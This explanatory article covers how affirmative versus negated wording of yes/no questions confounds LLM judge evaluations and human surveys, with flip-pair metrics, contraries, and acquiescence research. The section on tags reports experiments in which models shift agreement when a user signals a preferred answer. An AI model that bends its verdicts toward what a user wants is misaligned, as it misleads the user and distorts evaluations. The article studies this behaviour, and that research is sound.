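# Affirmative and negated question wording as a confound in AI evaluations

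## What consistent answers to a question and its negation look like

Developers and researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving them tasks and scoring their responses. Much of the scoring relies on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a solution is correct or whether a response breaks the safety policy. A person can answer these questions, but often another language model, called an LLM judge, does. In other tests, the model under study answers the question itself, such as whether it approves of some course of action.

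Many kinds of AI evaluation use questions with two possible answers. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic problems, a judge is instructed to compare each response with the correct answer and write "yes" if they match and "no" otherwise. The main safety score in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a "safe completion rate", based on a check that the model's responses and actions are not disallowed. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) presents factual claims to judges with prompts such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Google Research has split the grading of health advice into many small yes/no questions, on the hypothesis that this makes grading more consistent. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models whether they approve of or oppose particular choices in moral dilemmas.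 Forecasting tests use probabilities instead of verdicts, but the events in the questions from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) still either happen or do not.

Evaluators usually use only one wording of a question. Huang remarks that most audits ask once, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of existing frameworks for LLM judges in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. Using one wording is harmless only if the model would have given the opposite answer to the question's negation.

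### Polarity and flip pairs

A question's polarity is whether it asks if something is so (affirmative) or is not so (negated). "Is this text toxic?" is affirmative and "Is this text non-toxic?" is negated. An affirmative question can ask about a fault, as the first one does, because polarity is unrelated to approval. Which question counts as affirmative also depends on the property the evaluator starts from. An evaluator interested in safety will treat "Is it safe?" as affirmative, while one interested in harm will choose "Is it unsafe?" Either choice works as long as the evaluator sticks to it.

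English has several ways to negate a question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) includes questions that swap an adjective for its opposite ("correct" for "incorrect"), insert the word "not", or negate the proposition itself. Hwang and colleagues mix methods across their four tasks. In the negated versions, they ask whether an answer is "not truthful", a text is "non-toxic", a sentence is "incorrect", or a response "avoids" giving dangerous guidance. The affirmative version of the last question is whether the response provided any.

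Grading rubrics, the lists of criteria that many judges work through, also contain both polarities. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of legal writing, some criteria describe faults, so "true" means the fault is present and the response loses points. The judge's instructions include several paragraphs explaining this. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting criteria in the opposite polarity without changing what they measure. For example, "Fails to mention the recommended dose range" becomes "Mentions the recommended dose range". Whether a judge's verdicts stay consistent after this change has to be tested.

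An evaluator can test for consistency with a flip pair, which is an affirmative and a negated wording of one question, put separately to the same respondent about the same item. (The term comes from Huang, who uses it more broadly for two forms of a question that differ in any single feature of the response format.) A respondent that sees both wordings at once can make its answers match without having any settled view, so Huang sent every question as a fresh request with no memory of the others.

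A respondent's stance is its settled judgment of the matter, if it has one, separate from the form of its answer. Stances can't be observed directly, so Huang estimated them from numerical ratings of each course of action, collected on several scales and in several wordings, without using yes/no answers. A single yes/no answer takes much less work to collect but is a less robust estimate.

### Complementarity

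If the two wordings are exact opposites, a respondent with a stance should give opposite verdicts on them. For example, "yes, it is toxic" goes with "no, it is not non-toxic". Likewise, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to one. Both are forms of complementarity. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) illustrates it with two questions about 2035: whether women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate, and whether they will hold half or fewer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that fails this standard by assigning a probability of 0.5 to Trump being elected president and 0.7 to somebody else being elected.

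Requiring the probabilities for a question and its negation to sum to one is stricter than requiring opposite yes/no answers. Suppose a respondent says "yes" whenever its probability is above 0.5. If its two probabilities sum to one, its answers will be opposite, except when both are exactly 0.5. But opposite answers can also come from probabilities that don't sum to one, such as 0.9 and 0.4, which give a yes and a no but sum to 1.3.

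Complementarity requires a judge to reverse its answer when a question is negated, whereas stability under paraphrase, which researchers have studied more, requires it to give the same answer again. A judge that said "yes" to everything would therefore pass every paraphrase test but fail every flip pair. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether a response was "understandable" and, in another version, whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". They found that such rewordings can change verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models under test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with two equivalent prompts, in which the preferred response changed in 5 of 20 cases even after 20 trials with each prompt.

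Complementary answers can also be wrong. A judge that labels every toxic text harmless and every harmless text toxic can still be perfectly complementary. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same point about their paraphrase score, which a judge can max out by being wrong in the same way each time. They treat the instrument's stability and accuracy as separate questions.

### Four answer patterns

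With two answers to each of two questions, a flip pair can come out in four ways. Suppose a judge reads 100 texts under both wordings, with these results:

| "Is this text toxic?" | "Is this text non-toxic?" | Share | Texts | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | p10 | 50 | toxic |
| no | yes | p01 | 34 | non-toxic |
| yes | yes | p11 | 4 | contradictory: both |
| no | no | p00 | 12 | contradictory: neither |

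The notation comes from Hwang and colleagues. The first digit is the answer to the affirmative question, the second is the answer to the negated one, and 1 means yes.

An evaluator who asked only the affirmative question would count 50 + 4 yeses and report that 54% of the texts are toxic. One who asked only the negated question would count 50 + 12 noes and report 62%. The two reports would differ by eight percentage points, even though the judge and the 100 texts are the same.

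Two numbers describe what went wrong. The inconsistency rate is the share of flip pairs answered yes to both wordings or no to both:

inconsistency rate = p11 + p00 = 4% + 12% = 16%

The lean is half the difference between the yes/yes share and the no/no share:

lean = (p11 − p00) / 2 = (4% − 12%) / 2 = −4 percentage points

A positive lean is towards yes and a negative one towards no. The lean also equals the average rate of "yes" answers minus 50%, because a complementary judge answers "yes" exactly once per pair, however many of the texts are toxic. This judge answered "yes" to 54% of the affirmative questions and 38% of the negated ones, an average of 46%, so its lean is minus four points. The size of the lean is also half the gap between the two reported rates, 54% and 62%, which lie four points either side of 58%.

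A small lean can occur alongside a large inconsistency rate because the two kinds of contradiction cancel in the totals. A yes/yes pair raises the toxicity count under the affirmative wording and lowers it under the negated one, while a no/no pair does the opposite. If 8 texts in the example got yes/yes and 8 got no/no, both wordings would give 58% toxic and the lean would be zero, but the judge would still contradict itself on 16 texts. A respondent that tossed a fair coin for every answer would, on average, have a lean of zero and an inconsistency rate of 50%. Real models can come close to this or do worse. LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small model that Hwang and colleagues tested, contradicted itself on about 66% of pairs, averaged over four tasks, with a lean of only 0.2 points.

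The lean, in either direction, is at most half the inconsistency rate. A large lean therefore implies a lot of inconsistency, but inconsistency can also be high when the lean is small. An evaluator who compares only the totals from the two wordings will miss contradictions that a text-by-text comparison would catch.

The inconsistency rate also gives a minimum error rate for the judge, without requiring a list of correct answers. If the two wordings really are opposites, exactly one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong. The 16 contradictory pairs therefore contain 16 wrong answers out of the judge's 200, so its error rate, averaged over both wordings, is at least 8%. It could be higher, because the judge may also have been wrong about some of the 84 texts on which it was consistent. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses the same reasoning on rubric items that state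 one rule in an affirmative and in a negated sentence.

### Why a single wording hides the problem

A confound is something that varies along with the quantity of interest, so that a result could reflect either one. When an evaluator asks only "Is this text toxic?", a judge always gives the verdict "toxic" by answering "yes". A judge with a high bar for toxicity will report few toxic texts, but so will a judge with an ordinary bar and a habit of answering "no", and their answers will look the same. Huang points out that the order of the options adds a further complication, because if the prompt always lists "yes" first, the verdict "toxic", the word "yes" and the first position always occur together.

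The usual checks do little to separate a judge's opinion of an item from a preference for answering "yes" or "no". Asking the same question again reproduces the same preference. Comparing the judge with human raters helps somewhat, but Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a judge can agree well with people in the aggregate while its verdicts on individual items change with the phrasing. Where the judge and the raters disagree, the comparison also doesn't show whether the judge has a different opinion or just favors one word. Asking the negated question as well helps more, because a judge that consistently rates an item as toxic has to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

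An evaluation can also reverse a question by accident. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after review, in part because one of its factuality prompts reversed the meaning of the answers. A judge that answered correctly both times was therefore counted as disagreeing with itself, which inflated measured disagreement for every judge. They say that defects like this survived every check not designed to find them. Their current version automatically tests that no prompt asks the inverted question.

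Comparisons between published scores carry the same risk. OpenAI labeled the main safety metric in its GPT-5.6 report "not_unsafe", before the newer "safe completion rate", and Anthropic reports "harmless response rates" for Claude Opus 5. A metric's name does not show which wording the grader was given, and in the toxicity example the wording alone changed the score by eight points. OpenAI advises against direct comparison with scores from its earlier reports because policies, graders and datasets change.

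The four counts show that something has gone wrong, but not what caused it. The two wordings may differ in meaning. A person who thinks an act is optional can reject both "They should do it" and "They should not do it", and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) accounts for this asymmetry in its scoring. The respondent may also prefer one answer because of the word itself, its place on the page or the verdict it expresses, and so give it more often than its stance warrants. It may misread the negation. In Han and Kim's experiment, a judge observed that a counselor had summarized the conversation, then marked the counselor down under a rule against finishing without a summary. Finally, the contradiction may be random noise, since there is always some. When Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times on identical prompts, its verdicts disagreed 0.8% of the time.

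## When the negated wording is not an exact opposite

Matching answers to a flip pair indicate a problem only if the two wordings are exact opposites, and many pairs that look like exact opposites are not.

### Contradictories and contraries

Two statements are contradictories if, in every possible case, exactly one of them is true. "The argument is valid" and "The argument is invalid" are contradictories, because an invalid argument is one that isn't valid. Two statements are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false. "This policy is good" and "This policy is bad" are contraries, because a policy can be mediocre. Complementarity is a reasonable standard only for contradictories, since someone asked whether a mediocre policy is good and whether it is bad can correctly answer "no" to both questions.

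Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always produce its exact opposite, so someone who thinks telling her is optional can reject both "They should tell her" and "They should not tell her". The second sentence means that they have a duty to keep quiet, which is a stronger claim than that they have no duty to tell her. The exact opposite of the first is "It is not the case that they should tell her", but few people would put that in a questionnaire. Words like "might" cause the reverse problem, where someone can accept both wordings. It is usually right to agree with both "It might rain tomorrow" and "It might not rain tomorrow".

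The common ways of reversing a question leave different amounts of room for sensible matching answers:

| Method of reversal | Example | When matching answers make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite with no middle ground | valid / invalid | never |
| Opposite with middle ground | good / bad | "no" to both, for something mediocre |
| "Not" after "should" | should / should not | "no" to both, if the act is optional |
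| "Not" after "might" | might / might not | "yes" to both, if the outcome is uncertain |
| Opposed verb | approve / oppose | "no" to both, from someone indifferent |
| Denial | agree / disagree | "no" to both, from someone with no opinion |

When the two wordings are contraries, a judge may give the same answer to both without making a mistake, so the inconsistency rate is no longer a lower bound on the judge's error rate.

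### Forbidding and not allowing

Survey researchers found this problem long before anyone tested a language model. In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment in which a random half of the sample answered whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half answered whether it should "forbid" them. According to YouGov's *Question-wording and green levies* (2013), 54% of the second group would forbid the speeches, but 75% of the first group would not allow them.

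Each person answered only one question, so the data can't show who was inconsistent. But if the two halves of the sample were alike, and hearing one question wouldn't have changed anyone's answer to the other, the totals imply that at least 21% of people would have said "no" to both and that the lean was −10.5 points.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran their own experiments with the two verbs in the 1970s, and others followed. Results vary a lot. In the table below, the 1976 figures come from a statistics exercise, Runestone Academy's *Example 3.1*, and the 1989 figures from an overview by a director of surveys at CBS News, Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*

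| Year | Subject | Would forbid | Would not allow | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Speeches against democracy | 54% | 75% | 21 |
| 1976 | Speeches in favor of communism | 39% | 56% | 17 |
| 1989 | Marriages between blacks and whites | 19% | 32% | 13 |
| 1989 | Speech by an admitted communist | 34% | 35% | 1 |

In New Zealand, also in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. Frankovic regards double-digit differences as the exception. However, Bregje Holleman's 1999 meta-analysis of the published experiments, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, found that in general people say "no" to "forbid" more readily than they say "yes" to "allow". Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues point out in *Positive vs. Negative* (2016) that individual questions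 can still show no effect or the opposite one.

Researchers have proposed several causes. According to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, Rugg thought the word "forbid" made "the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". If so, the verbs differ in strength as well as direction, since "forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" can sound like approval.

Hippler and Schwarz argued in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986) that the forbid/allow asymmetry comes from indifferent people, who don't want to endorse either forbidding or allowing. Their four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. Later evidence is mixed. Holleman and colleagues cite one study in which the asymmetry disappeared when the researchers left out people who called themselves indifferent. They also cite an analysis that found no relation between the asymmetry and several measures of how strongly people held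 their views.

Alternatively, people may have the same opinion under both wordings but translate it into "yes" or "no" differently. Earlier work by Holleman, described in *Agree or Disagree?* (Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues, 2011), supports this. After correction for measurement error, answers to "forbid" and "allow" questions correlated as strongly as answers to two identical "forbid" questions did. Kamoen and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 28 people answering a survey on smoking policy that used wording pairs such as good/bad, easy/difficult and forbid/allow. Participants took equally long to read positive and negative questions the first time, but they went back to the negative ones more often. This suggests that they understood both equally well but had more trouble matching their opinion to an answer when the question was negative. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering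 attitudinal questions*, attribute the asymmetry to a higher response threshold for "forbid" answers.

A simplified example shows how thresholds would produce the gap. Suppose opposition to a speech runs from 0 to 10. If people say "yes, forbid it" only at 7 or above, and "yes, allow it" only at 4 or below, then everyone in between says "no" to both questions while holding a stable opinion. This explanation implies that the extra noes aren't mistakes. It fits most of the evidence and can accommodate Hippler and Schwarz's indifferent respondents, who would be in the middle.

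There is also a logical reason to expect a gap. Even if "allow" means exactly "not forbid", one question is whether the government should forbid something, and the other is whether it should not forbid it. Someone who thinks the government may decide either way can answer no to both.

Using a plain "not" instead of an opposed verb may reduce the wording effect on average, but not reliably for any particular question. Holleman and colleagues varied the wording of 16 statements on a Dutch voting advice website, which compares users' opinions with parties' positions, and analyzed answers from 31,112 users. Six statements had opposed verbs such as "allow" and "ban", and ten had an explicit negation such as "not". On a five-point scale, the negative wording made opinions look more favorable by an average of 0.05 points with opposed verbs and 0.02 points with explicit negations. This comparison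 is rough because the two groups contained different statements. Effects on individual statements varied much more, and the researchers estimated that 80% of those for explicit negations lay between −0.73 and +0.78 points. An evaluator therefore can't correct for two wordings that aren't exact opposites by subtracting the average effect.

### Questions that expect an answer

Even if two statements are exact contradictories, the questions made from them may not have opposite answers. "Don't you agree?" is negative in form, but people usually ask it when they expect agreement, so "yes" means "I agree." Taken literally, though, the question is whether the other person does not agree, so "yes" means "I don't agree." "No" is ambiguous in the same way, and so are the answers to more formal questions such as "Is it not correct that...?"

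*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* measures how much this matters for language models. Its 14,320 prompts ask about simple inferences, such as whether "Savir must be at the party" implies that Savir will probably be there. Five forms of question each have an affirmative and a negated version. Across 29 models, average accuracy on the affirmative questions was between 68% and 71% in every form. On the negated ones it depended heavily on the wording:

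| Negated question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Is it false that...? | 58% |
| Is it not probable that...? | 57% |
| Is it incorrect that...? | 56% |
| Is it invalid to conclude that...? | 49% |
| Does it not follow that...? | 29% |

The researchers also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" on identical content. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate "not". Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 13.7% for Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 10% to 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

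A model that was merely confused would get about half of these questions right, but Gemma got 13.7%, as if it were answering a different question. If "Is it not correct that...?" means "It's correct, isn't it?", then 86% of its answers were right. Ignoring the word "not" would produce the same answers, so these figures don't show whether the cause was a conversational reading or negation blindness. Neither explains why accuracy on "Is it not probable that...?", which has the same ambiguity, was about the same as on "Is it incorrect that...?" The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the results apply to quick answers.

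The true/false form avoids this ambiguity but has a subtler problem. One item states that Savir might be at the party, then asks whether it is true, or in the negated version false, that Savir will probably be there. The answer key lists "no" for the "true" version and "yes" for the "false" version. But the premise doesn't establish whether Savir will probably be there, so a respondent could reasonably answer "no" to both. "Is it valid to conclude...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude...?" don't have this problem. Gemma 4 31B, the most accurate model, scored 100% on the valid/invalid questions and 85% on the true/false ones. GPT-oss 120B scored lower on the valid/invalid questions (63%) than on the true/false ones (85%), so the problem can explain only some of the errors.

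Inexact negations also can't explain all of the preference for one answer, because it appears on affirmative questions too. On these, Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance both on items where "yes" was correct and on items where "no" was correct, and counting only affirmative questions raised the number to just 10.

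The negated questions in another benchmark differ from the plain ones in more than polarity. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to classify short texts about law, finance and medicine. One text is from a person who wants to sue a large chain after its local store closed. The plain question is "Is this a courts question?" and the negated one is "This is not a courts question, correct?" Besides adding a negation, the second version turns the question into a statement and adds a request for agreement. If a model gives matching answers, any of these changes could be the reason. A "no" is also hard to interpret, because it can mean "No, that's incorrect" or "No, it isn't." The benchmark's paraphrases include "This is a courts question, correct?", which would be a better comparison for the negated version.

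The models' average accuracy on the yes/no questions was between 52% and 61%, and no model answered every question correctly for even one text. Kim and colleagues take this as a failure to reason consistently across wordings. But a perfect score is a demanding standard, because each text has about 63 yes/no questions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only about half of the texts. The models' average accuracy was also close to chance, so their low consistency is weak evidence about negation in particular.

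### How much a tag changes

A tag is a short addition such as "right?" that turns a statement into a question. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested the effect of tags on 106 models without using negation at all. The prompts concern 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Models had to reply "yes" or "no" to a neutral question about one option and to statements ending in "right?" or "maybe?" Parikh then asked the same about the other option, so a model's preference for one name cancels out. The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers:

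| Neutral wording | Neutral question | "..., right?" | "..., maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| Luna or Willow. Is Luna the better choice? | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71 | 54 | 75 |

In the first wording, "maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than "right?" on average, and it drew more agreement in 103 of the 106 models. Part of this difference comes from meaning. With "maybe?" at the end, the statement can amount to a question about whether Luna could be better, and a model can say "yes" to that for both names. "I should go with Luna, maybe?" is harder to read this way, but the difference was still 21 points.

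The effect of "right?" compared with the neutral question is less stable, and its sign can depend on how the neutral question is worded. GPT-4o mini agreed with "right?" 14 points more often than with the neutral question when the prompt named both options, but 11 points less often when the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh found that a wording that raises agreement with the neutral question by 10 points raises agreement with "right?" by only about 6, so the tag's apparent effect falls. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the same model gives in to pressure or resists it, depending on which neutral question is the baseline.

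A tag puts social pressure on the respondent by showing which answer the user wants, but models respond differently to different forms of this pressure. In the first wording, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. The newer models seem to resist the tag itself, because they agree more when the user states the same preference plainly. If only one question in a flip pair had a tag, the measured effect of polarity would include this reaction.

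The neutral questions also show what contraries can do to a lean. If "Luna is better" and "Willow is better" were exact opposites, consistent models would average 50% "yes" answers. But the names may be equally good, in which case a model can reject both. Either name may also be good enough, so a model can say "yes" twice to "Should I go with...?" Treating the two options as a flip pair would give a lean of −19 points in one wording and +21 in another, for almost exactly the same models. (Some of the noes may be refusals to choose, which Parikh's method can't distinguish from disagreement.)

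### Checking whether a pair is fair

A flip pair is fair if the respondent's view of the item settles both answers, and settles them in opposite directions. An evaluator can check for most problems before running a test:

1. Look for an item that deserves the same answer twice. Borderline, optional, unknown and irrelevant cases are good places to start. If such an item exists, either reword the question or leave items of that kind out.
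2. Write out what "yes" and "no" mean under each wording. If an answer has two readings, as it does with "Is it not...?" and "Don't you...?", choose another form.
3. Compare the wordings for any other change, such as a tag, a stronger verb or a switch from a question to a statement.

"Toxic" and "non-toxic" are exact opposites if the instructions set the same threshold for both. The two wordings that Hwang and colleagues used for dangerous guidance are less clearly exact opposites. A cake recipe doesn't provide dangerous guidance, but a judge might hesitate to say that it "avoids" doing so, because "avoids" can suggest that there was some reason to provide it. "Is the response free of dangerous guidance?" would be closer to an exact opposite.

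To find problems that show up only in the answers, the evaluator can offer "neither" as a third option on a sample of items. If most of the items that got the same answer to both wordings now get "neither", the wordings probably left a gap. Trying a second negated form, such as "invalid" alongside "not valid", shows whether the result depends on how the question is negated. The evaluator can also include items with obvious answers. A gap between "toxic" and "non-toxic" might explain why a model answers no to both about a sarcastic remark, but not about a text full of slurs.

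## Agreement bias in survey respondents and human raters

Some people say "yes" to both halves of a flip pair even when the two wordings are exact opposites. The best-studied reason is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with assertions regardless of their content. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied it since the 1940s and still disagree about its causes. It matters for AI because people label data and rate model outputs, and evaluators often check an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human raters.

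### Other reasons for saying yes

People may say "yes" simply because they agree. They may also want to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability, or they may not be paying attention. A flip pair such as "I vote in every election" and "I don't vote in every election" can separate some of these cases:

| What the respondent does | Answers to the flip pair | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees sincerely | opposite | none |
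| Gives the flattering answer | opposite | none |
| Acquiesces | "yes" to both | towards yes |
| Answers at random | all four patterns equally often | none on average |
| Overlooks the "not" | the same answer twice | depends on how many people accept the affirmative statement |

Asking a question in both affirmative and negated form can't detect social desirability bias, because the false answers are consistent with each other. Someone who falsely claims to vote in every election will also reject the statement "I do not vote in every election."

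Respondents who overlook the "not" in a negated statement can appear acquiescent. Suppose 10% of respondents overlook it and everybody otherwise answers honestly. If 80% of people accept the affirmative statement, 8% of the sample will say "yes" to both versions and 2% will say "no" to both, a lean of +3 points. If only 20% accept it, the lean will be −3 points. A researcher who asked only about popular opinions could therefore mistake this misreading for acquiescence.

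One form of acquiescence can't be detected by adding "not" to a statement. Bentler, Jackson and Messick argued in 1971 that some people accept almost any description of themselves but reject statements that deny one. Such a person says "yes" to "I am cheerful" and "no" to "I am not cheerful", so the two answers are consistent. The bias becomes visible only when the questionnaire also includes "I am gloomy" and the person says "yes" to that too.

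### The dispute over response styles

In 1946 the psychologist Lee Cronbach described "response sets", habits that lead people to answer differently than they would if the same content were presented in another form. The encyclopedia article *Response Sets* cites his work on guessing, where some people answer only if they are certain and others attempt every item. Researchers first thought of acquiescence in a similar way. *The Psychology of Acquiescence* (Messick, 1966) describes the original idea that people differ consistently in how likely they are to agree with items they don't know how to answer, for instance because they lack the knowledge.

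Agreement bias became an important idea because of the F-scale, a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes in which agreeing always counted as authoritarian, so anyone who agreed with everything would get a high score. Douglas Jackson gave the same people the original statements and a reversed set, and found that those who agreed with one set tended to agree with the other. *The American Voter* (1960), a study of US elections, showed that less educated people had seemed more authoritarian only because they were more inclined to agree. In the same year, Arthur Couch and Kenneth Keniston treated the tendency to agree as a personality trait, dividing people into "yeasayers" and "naysayers".

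Leonard Rorer argued in *The Great Response-Style Myth* (1965) that there was no good evidence that response styles such as acquiescence had more than a trivial influence on answers to personality and attitude questionnaires. According to *Acquiescent Response Tendency* (2005), some researchers seized on Rorer's paper and a few others to avoid having to balance their scales, despite a strong consensus that acquiescence needed correcting.

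Both sides of the debate over agreement bias may have been right, but about different questionnaires. *Authoritarianism Scales And Response Bias* concludes that agreement bias was a major factor in the authoritarianism scales but not in the MMPI, a long personality inventory. It attributes the difference partly to the authoritarianism scales' ambiguous items and one-directional scoring. It also interprets the bias as a response to uncertainty rather than a mechanical habit. If that is correct, an AI evaluation that always asks whether a response is "helpful" resembles the authoritarianism scales more than the MMPI, because "helpful" is vague and "yes" always counts in the same direction.

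By 1999 there were enough experiments to estimate a typical size. Jon Krosnick's review of survey research from that year put it at about 10 percentage points, based on several kinds of comparison:

- Across 10 studies, 52% of people on average agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both.
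- Across eight studies, 14 percentage points more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view when the question offered both sides.

The 10-point figure is a gap between two wordings, so it corresponds to a lean of about +5 points. In the seven studies that counted contradictions, the lean was similar, at +6, but the inconsistency rate was 32%. Acquiescence can't explain the 10% who disagreed with both statements. Some of them may have overlooked a negation, or the statements may not have been exact opposites.

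### Conspiracy beliefs asked both ways

Much of what researchers know about belief in conspiracy theories comes from questions that respondents can answer by agreeing. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, reviewed 60 articles on false beliefs. Of the 28 that used survey questions about a false or conspiratorial statement, 27 used an agree/disagree, true/false or yes/no format.

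Hill and Roberts took questions from this literature, added some of their own, and wrote a reversed version of each. For example, respondents saw either "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" or the same sentence with "DID NOT". They used 53 questions in six surveys between 2016 and 2021. According to their appendix, the three American samples had 794, 1,992 and 2,055 people, and the three Chinese samples had 1,109, 1,025 and 1,058. They randomly assigned which version of each question a person got, and no one answered both, as in Rugg's forbid/allow experiment.

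For 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the claim when they could do so by agreeing. The table gives some of the larger gaps, in percent of respondents:

| Claim | Agreed with the original | Rejected the reversed version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about newly found Clinton emails | 64 | 22 | 42 |
| New emails changed the FBI director's conclusion that Clinton should face no charges | 44 | 11 | 33 |
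| Candidates should accept the outcome even if they narrowly lose | 80 | 52 | 28 |
| Trump refused to say in a debate whether he would concede | 53 | 32 | 21 |
| People sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The one exception was a question about whether US officials had planned the attacks of September 11, 2001, where the gap was 12.5 points in the other direction. Hill and Roberts suspect that they worded the reversed version badly. It said that officials had tried to prevent the attacks, which is a stronger claim than saying they hadn't planned them.

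Several other reversals were inexact. For example, it could be false both that Trump refused to say whether he would concede and that he said he would. Hill and Roberts therefore repeated the analysis with only the 35 questions whose reversals they considered unambiguous. Of the questions in the table, these included only the one about the FBI director's conclusion. The average bias was 8.9 points for the 35 questions and 7.3 for the other 18, so inexact reversals don't explain the result. Hill and Roberts appear to define bias as half the gap, as with the lean. If so, the typical gap was about 15 to 18 points.

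The bias was towards agreement, whether or not the statement contained a negation. Some of the original statements contained the "not", including the claim that Barack Obama "was not really born in the United States", which had a gap of 43 points in favor of agreeing among Chinese respondents. If every original had been affirmative, people who dislike or misread negated sentences could have produced a similar gap.

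Agreement bias distorts estimates of rare beliefs more than estimates of common ones. If 5% of people believe a rumor and another 7% agree with it out of habit, a poll will report that 12% believe it, though most of those people don't. The bias can also exaggerate differences between groups. For widely reported fake headlines, people whose politics matched the story scored 15 points higher on belief than others with the original question wording, but only 8 points higher when the wording was reversed. Respondents seem to have been especially ready to agree with claims that suited their side.

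Hill and Roberts originally reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as *The American Voter* had. But the survey company had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and when Hill and Roberts corrected this error in 2025, more educated people seemed to acquiesce more.

Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, who had found the error, investigated this odd result in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (2026) by repeating the experiment on two platforms in August 2025. On Lucid, the platform that Hill and Roberts had used, the average gap was 11.7 points among 2,193 people, compared with 14.7 in the original data. On Bovitz, a panel with a better record for response quality, the gap was only 4.9 points among 3,036 people, and education made no difference. Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their postgraduate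 degrees, caused the strange pattern on Lucid. Attention checks didn't fully remove the pattern.

Random clicking would not have produced this gap, because it makes "true" and "false" equally likely under both wordings. Overlooking the "not" would have had the opposite effect for false claims, which most people reject. The careless respondents must have chosen "true" more often than "false". Some people apparently agree when they aren't paying attention, so carelessness and acquiescence aren't really rival explanations here. On this evidence, more than half of the gap in a cheap online sample may come from respondents whom a better panel would not include.

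### Why people agree

According to Hill and Roberts, Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) gives three interpretations of agreement bias. Agreeing might be a personality trait, a response to the higher status of the person asking, or a rule of thumb for people who don't know what to answer.

Krosnick developed the last of these into a theory about saving effort. To answer well, a respondent must understand the question, search memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the options. A tired or bored respondent may skip most of this and agree because agreeing is polite. A respondent who makes some effort may still agree too often, because people tend to look first for reasons a statement is true and may stop before looking for reasons it is false.

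Fairly broad evidence suggests that effort plays a role in acquiescence. People acquiesce more when a question is hard, when they are tired and when the researcher encourages them to guess. Acquiescence is also more common among people with weaker cognitive skills and those who don't enjoy thinking. The large difference between the two panels in the experiment by Cruz and colleagues is also consistent with a role for effort.

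Other results fit this explanation less well. People don't acquiesce more on topics that matter less to them, although they presumably put less effort into those. Hill and Roberts still found gaps on factual questions where respondents could earn money by giving accurate probabilities. In three studies, Henninger and Plieninger (2020, *Different Styles, Different Times*) found that people took longer to agree with rating-scale items than to give other answers. If people mostly agreed to save time, agreeing should have been faster. But this is only indirect evidence, because most agreement is sincere and may be slow for other reasons.

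Deference has weaker support as an explanation for acquiescence. Some researchers found more acquiescence among people of lower social status, but about as many looked for this and didn't find it. The online surveys had no interviewer to defer to, though respondents may still have assumed that the researchers knew the facts. Cruz and colleagues tested a version of this idea, in which educated people half-remember a news story and trust the survey for the details. If that were right, the link between education and acquiescence should be weaker for recent, well-known stories. On Lucid, however, a 2024 rumor about immigrants eating pets produced a gap of nearly 25 points among people who claimed a postgraduate degree. Cruz and colleagues also found no relationship between acquiescence and political knowledge.

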